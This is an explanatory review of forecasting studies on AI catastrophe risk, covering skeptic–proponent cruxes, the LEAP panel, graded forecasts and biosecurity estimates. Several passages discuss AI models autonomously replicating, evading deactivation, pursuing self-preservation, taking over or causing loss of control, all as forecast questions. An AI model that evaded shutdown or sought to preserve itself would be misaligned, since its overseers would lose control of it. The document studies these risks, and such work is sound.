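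In this study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. As in the tournament, a future in which AI ruled over a large surviving population would not count.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median proponent 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarized each other's views and tried to think of cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. They asked participants to think for about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, participants gave the probability of C and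 their forecast for U if C happened, and the researchers used the averaging rule to calculate the forecast for U if C didn't happen. The researchers dropped 13 of the 647 sets of answers, including six that still implied a negative probability after they asked for revisions.

Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median proponent's from 25% to 20%. Six proponents lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but the skeptics' arguments had little to do with it. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had underestimated how seriously governments and the public would take the risk, or how likely they were to regulate AI. One of those three went from 60% to 30%, the largest drop in the study. A fourth went from 65% to 55% and said the discussions had made it seem more likely that AI would take over without wiping people out, so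 this person was not necessarily less worried about losing control to AI. A fifth had seen evidence that early humans were less deadly to related species than the forecaster had thought, and the sixth gave no reason.

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One raised theirs from 0.4% to 1.1% after coming to worry about a period in which AIs were gaining control but were not yet clearly superior to people. Another doubled their forecast because most other participants had given higher ones. A third lowered theirs partly because regulation seemed likely to make the technology stagnate.

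Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why so little changed. In a closing survey, each side summarized the other's best arguments much as the other side did, although some participants complained that their opponents had misread them.

### The best question they found

One question stood out for bringing the two sides closer. It concerns METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. For a Yes, METR "or a project with similar objectives" must, by December 31, 2030, "conclude that state-of-the-art AI models have the ability to" do three things:

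- "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", meaning detailed plans that they could carry out to copy themselves without direct human help;
- "effectively acquire resources", whether physical, digital or of some other kind;
- "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'", which means outside a controlled environment.

Tests that closely simulate real conditions would count, and the testers would decide for themselves what is effective. The median proponent gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%.

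There were 121 ways to pair a skeptic with a proponent. For 49 of those pairs, one of the two versions of this question was expected to remove more disagreement than any other question due by 2030. No other question came first for more than seven pairs. The pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, gave these forecasts:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (proponent) | Gap |
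|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a Yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise chance of a Yes is 22%, and with that weighting the question should remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also give the reduction as 1.2 percentage points, but they seem to have calculated this by taking 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap, even though the 5.35% is measured on the logarithmic scale. A plain average of the two possible gaps gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

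Either way the effect is small. A Yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, so they converge only if the answer is No and Yael becomes less worried. With Yael's own 31.5% probability of a Yes, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points, because her possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one. The expected convergence comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that a Yes is less likely than she thinks.

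The participants also disagreed about what a Yes would mean. Most would have become more worried, and two skeptics would have raised their estimates to 5%, one from 0.5% and the other from 0.02%. But one proponent would have dropped from 60% to 3%. This person thought testers were unlikely to risk giving such a powerful system the chance to escape, so one that demonstrated these abilities to them was probably safe and cooperating. A skeptic objected that a model might only barely pass, and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards.

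The wording is loose as well. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong wondered whether evading deactivation meant renting space from several cloud companies, so that spare copies could take over, or breaking into secure private computing centers. The second is much harder, and a forecaster with that in mind would give a much lower probability. (Whether the incidents of 2026 come close to either is a separate matter.)

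### What else each side would learn from

Apart from the METR question, the two sides had little use for each other's cruxes. This table gives the group medians for some of the questions due by 2030:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: proponents | Chance: skeptics | Uncertainty removed: proponents | Uncertainty removed: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
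| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts chosen by the proponents accept a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
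| An AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The proponents' list leans toward research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Many skeptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard and doubted that AIs would seek power by default, so they cared more about lethal technology and real examples of harm. Progress in AI ability hardly mattered to them, and the median skeptic would barely change their forecast if an AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

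Each group's most informative near-term question was whether people it already trusts would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people who reason as they do had changed their minds by 2030, something must have happened to justify it, and doubt that participants meant to copy their peers. Participants didn't extend the same trust to the other side, which can drive the two groups further apart. One proponent at 30% would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. A skeptic at one in a billion would not update either way. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, so the gap would probably widen slightly. This question had the worst value of discrimination of all those considered.

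Even people on the same side could draw opposite conclusions from the same outcome. One question with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. Proponents gave this a median of 43% and skeptics 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. But participants disagreed about what such growth would imply, which made the question less useful as a crux than the gap in forecasts suggests. Ten of the 22 would have become more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. One proponent would have put the risk at 60%, because AI powerful enough to transform the economy is powerful enough to do great harm. Another would have put it at 1%, because the resolution criteria exclude anything produced by AI outside human control, and such growth would therefore mean that people had learned to control very capable systems.

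These conditional forecasts are also fragile. The researchers asked in both the ten-minute and one-hour formats about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. In the ten-minute format, the median proponent would have raised their forecast to 37% after such disasters, but in the one-hour format the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting point. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The researchers also resampled the participants to see how much the question rankings depended on who took part. The top few questions for proponents were stable, but among skeptics the order below the top few was mostly noise.

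### Near-agreement over a thousand years

At the suggestion of one participant, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, whether AI caused these by itself or people misused it. (The median country stood at about 5.7 at the time.)

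| When one of these outcomes happens | Proponents | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that proponents give a 40% chance to at least one of these outcomes and skeptics give 30%. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, which can happen because medians from separate questions need not be consistent. Part of the agreement comes from the wider definition. The skeptics put existential catastrophe by 2100 at around 0.1%, but gave 7.6% to this broader set of outcomes by the same date. Several objected to the idea that they weren't concerned about AI, and one wrote that even a 1% risk was high.

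The rest of the disagreement comes from the longer term. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among skeptics and 88% among proponents. But the median proponent expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and a fair chance that society would build powerful AI without using it widely. Respondents may not all have had the same event in mind, because the question doesn't specify whether people who defer to AI advisers acting in their interest count as displaced.

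Nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years, so the similarity between the 30% and 40% forecasts may not mean much. If the two sides do agree, though, much of their dispute is about timing and severity, and questions that resolve by 2030 can't provide much evidence about whether trouble will come in 2060 or 2400.

### Questions from interviews with experts

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for good questions another way, by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named an event that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, often 2030. The interviewee then assumed this event had happened and named a later one, and so on, building a branching tree of possible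 futures. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions, and a team of writers turned the results into 75 forecasting questions.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, then about 20 minutes on each of those that did well and a few others. The researchers compared 13 of the 75 questions with ten popular AI questions from Manifold and Metaculus. Among questions due by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could have been due to chance.

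| Question | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| By 2030, do AI systems shut many people out of money, voting or other basics of life? | 3.55% |
| By 2030, does revenue from deep learning reach a set level? | 1.68% |
| By 2050, do developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power? | 1.59% |
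| By 2030, are pathogens that could cause extinction feasible? | 1.37% |
| Best question from the platforms | 0.28% |

The second question could resolve Yes in several ways. For example, AI systems might keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of its people for over a year. On average, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate of extinction by 13 if the question resolved Yes, and the experts would almost double theirs. The fourth question has the same $5 million threshold and covers the same kinds of behavior as the Manifold question about developers shutting down their own system, and the institute did post some of its best questions on forecasting sites.

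The ninefold advantage is encouraging, but it comes from the ratings of eight people who all put the risk below 1% and had recently spent weeks in the adversarial collaboration. With so few raters, one person can decide the ranking, and McCaslin and colleagues note that the average for the question about AI shutting people out was high largely because of one strongly positive rating. For every question, at least one rater would have learned little or nothing from the answer. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because most of the 13 questions had already done well in an earlier round of ratings, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity and nobody had written them as warning signs of extinction. Careful filtering may therefore explain part of the gain that the researchers credit to the interviews.

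The method shows little sign of finding questions that would move both sides. Eleven worried experts rated random subsets of the final questions, so each question had only four to six expert answers. The experts ranked a question about AI making purchases by itself second among those due by 2030, although the researchers had picked it at random from the bottom half of the first round. The superforecasters ranked it last. News that extinction-level pathogens were feasible would nearly double the superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI and lower the experts' by about a fifth.

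### Why one question is unlikely to settle it

The averaging rule helps to explain why neither study found a decisive question. Suppose there were one, after which a proponent and a skeptic would share the forecast h if the answer was Yes and the forecast l if it was No. Then their present gap must be

gap = (proponent's P(C) − skeptic's P(C)) × (h − l)

At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the two sides' median forecasts for 2100 were about 25 percentage points apart. If both sides would move to 50% after a Yes on a 2030 question and to almost zero after a No, their probabilities of a Yes would have to be about 50 points apart. A decisive question for 2030 therefore requires a disagreement about 2030 at least as large as the one about 2100.

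The groups did disagree by that much on some questions, but those questions had little bearing on their forecasts of catastrophe. The median proponent gave an 80% chance that the US government would require AI testing before release by 2030, and the median skeptic gave it 10%. The medians were 65% and 14% on whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing goals such as self-preservation as a means to other ends. Neither median participant would have changed their forecast of catastrophe at all on learning either answer. The groups were 24 points apart on the METR question, which did matter to both, but a difference of that size could have closed the gap between their catastrophe forecasts only if both believed that a Yes made catastrophe almost certain and a No ruled it out.

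The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if people who disagree this much had a near-term question that would move both sides, they would already disagree less. This is presumably because people can use evidence to argue about the next few years, so they would have narrowed a dispute about that period by now.

The long wait until 2100 makes agreement harder to reach. A proponent who expects most of the danger after 2030 has little reason to lower her estimate if the next few years are quiet, and the median proponent's estimate would fall only to about 23% after a No on the METR question. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 0.4% chance to seeing evidence that would raise her estimate to 25%. By the skeptics' own estimates, then, any agreement will almost certainly have to come from proponents lowering theirs. But proponents think a Yes on the METR question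 is more likely than skeptics do, and using their probability in place of the skeptics' own makes the median skeptic's value of information about 120 times higher. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a mismatch like this is an opportunity to bet.

Some of the dispute is about how to estimate the risk rather than about particular events. One proponent observed that skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which makes extinction look unlikely. Proponents do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive, which makes survival look unlikely. It's hard to think of an event by 2030 that would show which list is the right place to start. Forecasters may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous systems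 may imagine one defying a government, while someone who doesn't may imagine one that meets the question's wording only on a technicality.

Several answers together could still move people a long way, but the adversarial collaboration didn't test this, because the researchers asked about one question at a time. People also may not change their forecasts as they predict. Proponents mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet during the same two months three of them lowered their forecasts because of how governments and the public were responding. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as the 2030 questions resolve, whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would.

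## Expert panels and published predictions graded year by year

Participants in the studies of cruxes had to guess how they would react to future events. Other projects record how people actually react, because the same people forecast AI progress repeatedly or grade their predictions after a year. Most of the predictions they have graded so far are about AI's capabilities rather than its dangers.

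### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. Its 339 experts include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute sends out new questions roughly once a month, usually on one theme, such as robotics or security, and asks participants to explain their answers in writing.

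A published figure, such as a benchmark score or AI's share of US electricity use, settles most of the questions. Nobody publishes one for broader questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence exists, so the panel's own vote will count as the answer to some of them.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Profession explained very little of the disagreement. In pairwise comparisons between professions, 32 of 408 differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists, for example, were not reliably more skeptical of AI than people who build it.

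In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute repeated an old question for the first time. In summer 2025, panelists had forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists spread their probability over the levels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level among people who answered both times:

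| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. Their most common choice for the likeliest level rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. But individual forecasts moved in both directions over the same nine months, with about 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

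This scale measures how much a technology changes society, for good or ill, so a higher level doesn't mean more worry. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

Another question was about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

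The median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, if it ever does. The median superforecaster said 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts. The two studies used different people and definitions, so comparing their dates doesn't show whether forecasters changed their minds, but superforecasters in the later study didn't expect slower progress than experts on this question.

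### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute's first report on the panel, in November 2025, misstated a forecast about AI progress by 2030. The question had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid", rather than "slow" or "moderate", as the best description of progress when the institute polled them at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the report described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the error, and a critic who writes as titotal explained why it mattered and helped persuade the institute to fix it.

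The predicted share depends on two things besides the chance of rapid progress:

expected share = P(rapid) × (share choosing "rapid" if it is) + P(not rapid) × (share choosing "rapid" if it isn't)

Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance and trusts the panel, expecting 90% of it to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 1% otherwise. Another gives rapid progress only a 4% chance but thinks a fifth of the panel would choose "rapid" even if it were not. Both would predict that about 23% of the panel will choose "rapid".

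The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalizes the squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the average. If it penalized the absolute error instead, the first forecaster would do best to answer 1%, because she thinks that is the likelier result. Probably few people worked this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had simply given his probability.

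The institute asked about votes because they can be counted, which lets it score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger also argued that the method separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what the panelist expects peers to conclude. titotal accepted the need for a scorable question but suggested asking for the plain probability as well.

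The institute corrected the wording and now reports that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It couldn't correct the answers, because nobody knows which question each respondent had in mind. The problem affects only one of the report's 18 questions, but that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and its result is probably the one most likely to be quoted by itself.

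### Forecasts for 2025 from people worried about AI

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the coming year. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers and mostly proponents. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

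| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

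These are good forecasts, especially compared with those from the 2022 tournament, but they covered only one year. Some of the starting scores also come from OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was open. The record on FrontierMath was 2% before o3, and people who answered after the announcement had a much easier question.

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Some forecasters had expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores because of the scrutiny that would follow.

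Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only five benchmarks over a single year, a modest advantage for either group could easily have gone undetected.

There is also a reason not to expect a large one. Someone can have long timelines because she expects benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because she expects them to rise quickly but considers them weak evidence that AI can do a real job. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a forecaster who at one point expected artificial general intelligence around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. If Epoch AI is right, the two could agree on every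 row of the table and still disagree just as much about when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

The forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, at the high end of the growth rates people mentioned, would have given only $19 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

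### A scenario graded against the calendar

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later, so they had reason to expect slower progress than the story describes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as about an 80th-percentile fast outcome and reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028.

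Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast AI had progressed compared with the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 100% would mean that progress was on schedule, and 50% that it was taking twice as long as predicted. They estimated an overall pace of roughly 65%, though they thought most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace.

The 65% depends heavily on how they combined the results. Grouping the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%, but counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures, so they at least didn't choose the most flattering ones. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, but it also dropped some older predictions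 and graded others differently, so not all of the increase reflects faster progress.

The largest error in the August grading was about public attention, which had not grown as the authors predicted. In the story, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research scored badly partly because they now think they overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story.

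The forecasters placed their scenario at the 80th percentile for speed, so somewhat slower progress in reality is a good result for them. It is weaker evidence about the catastrophe, because all the predictions they have graded so far concern events before the story splits into its two endings.

The team has changed its timelines several times, in both directions:

- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.
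- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount.
- In August the team's timelines got slightly shorter again.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

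The November change followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The team based a large revision on a rough estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Judgment also played a part in April, when Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

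These people clearly revise their views when results come in. In each case they revised a date, and moving a date doesn't by itself change the chance that the resulting AI would be dangerous.

### Two forecasters grade themselves

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, came third in the AI Digest survey. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and predicted $17 billion for the revenue question. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the new year, including five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by December and five harder ones that she gave about 20%. She scored them in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

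| Subject | Task at 80% | Task at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player: not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Designing games | A simple visual novel: probably done | A game as good as her favorites: not done |
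| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | A paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

AI systems had proved more than a dozen open results by then, but several people told Cotra that AI still could not explain its research well enough to write the paper alone. She decided that her forecast had "been beaten in spirit".

Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough check gives a similar answer. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrived evenly, and she counted roughly four. But if only the short film follows by December, she will finish with four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, exactly as many as she predicted. Scoring early makes forecasts look too slow, because AI can reach a milestone before its deadline, but nobody can show that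 a forecast was too fast until the deadline has passed.

The same problem affects the broadest of these assessments, by the writer Benjamin Todd, who is also a LEAP panelist. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

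| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic at $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July |
| AI assists with 4% of work by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
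| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

Some of these misses are too large for early scoring to explain, and Todd's own forecasts on the two benchmarks had been higher than most. The mathematics result also favors some LEAP experts' forecasts over others'. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. A forecaster at 81% gains 1.4 bits on one at 30%, which is moderate evidence from a single question. Todd had given the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

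He attributes his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

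By contrast, Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades a collection of public statements, found that most of the predictions it checked for 2025 had overestimated AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Taylor marks this false "in the relevant sense". She also marks as false a forecaster's prediction, given a 60% chance, that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. That prediction turned out to be less than a year too early.

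The difference probably comes from whose forecasts each graded. Taylor picked notable statements about the near future, and she points out that people who make them tend to expect impressive results. Todd included panels and surveys that also cover people who would never have volunteered a prediction. The year matters too. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. He also called Eric Schmidt's forecast that AI would soon excel at mathematics "pure fantasy", but Schmidt, a former head of Google, was right.

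### Predictions about danger

Far fewer of the graded predictions concerned danger. The AI Digest survey came closest, with four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The fourth question, on persuasion, was void because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

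The average Brier score of those three forecasts is 0.26, so a group that forecast benchmarks well did slightly worse here than if it had answered 50% each time. But three questions about one company are very little evidence, and the biggest error came from underestimating the danger. Many respondents had doubted that a model could really help people with only basic training to make such weapons. The ratings are also about what a model could help someone do, so a skeptic can accept all three increases and still expect no disaster.

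Taylor graded one prediction of danger. In 2025 the policy researcher Miles Brundage expected AI capabilities that could cause a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, to arrive that year. She judged this likely false because she saw no strong indication that it was true. But Brundage predicted only that the capabilities would exist, and they might exist for some time before anyone used them to cause such harm.

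Cotra gave the most explicit probabilities. Her January post on Planned Obsolescence put the chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, and the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control at 0.5%. If the year ends without a loss of control, her log score on that forecast will be only 0.007 bits worse than that of someone who said it was impossible. The result will therefore be almost no evidence of how well she forecasts loss of control, even though she has a good record on the tasks.

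Her numbers also show that someone can expect much faster AI progress without thinking loss of control is likely. She attributed nearly all of the 0.5% to futures in which AI automates research midway through the year, which implies only about a one in 20 chance of losing control by December even after automation. If the early results had convinced her to double her forecast of automation, the chance of losing control would have risen to about 1%. In August she wrote that she didn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the extreme milestones. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks like that are also easier for AI. She still thought an explosion of AI progress could happen in 2026.

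*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the results of LEAP's spring 2026 questions on catastrophe but doesn't compare them with an earlier round, so LEAP can't yet show whether its experts' view of the risk has changed.

Some people outside these projects did connect faster progress with danger. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed. Paul Christiano said that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, a change in his timeline, though he may not have changed his view of how dangerous it would be. Mowshowitz also found that many people remained skeptical.

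The median skeptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration said in advance that AI solving a Millennium Prize problem would hardly affect how worried they were. Skeptics who did not become more worried after AI solved one are therefore not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

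## Forecasts of dangerous abilities, incidents and harm

Other forecasting questions are more directly about danger than those on mathematics problems. They cover whether AI could help a person start an epidemic, and whether an AI system has broken into a computer by itself or caused deaths. A few of these questions now have answers, and a series of incidents that began in July 2026 is relevant to several more.

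### AI and epidemics

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how each of thirteen abilities that language models might gain would change the estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. If AI could do that, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5%, and the generalists' answers were similar.

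Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute, working with the testing group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025. *AI and biological risk*, a post on LessWrong, reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. The institute thinks that by then AI could probably also give strong long-form answers to questions about biological threats, another of the thirteen abilities.

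 The institute thinks AI had probably gained another of the thirteen abilities by then too, giving strong long-form answers to questions about biological threats.

The experts' own answers implied that this news should multiply their estimate of the risk by five, but a later survey suggests that forecasters don't revise their estimates that way. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after the o3 result. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. These were different people, and some may not have heard about o3. But someone who imagines a model that can match virologists probably also imagines it being formidable in other ways, and passing the test looks less alarming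 once a commercial chatbot has done it and no epidemic has followed.

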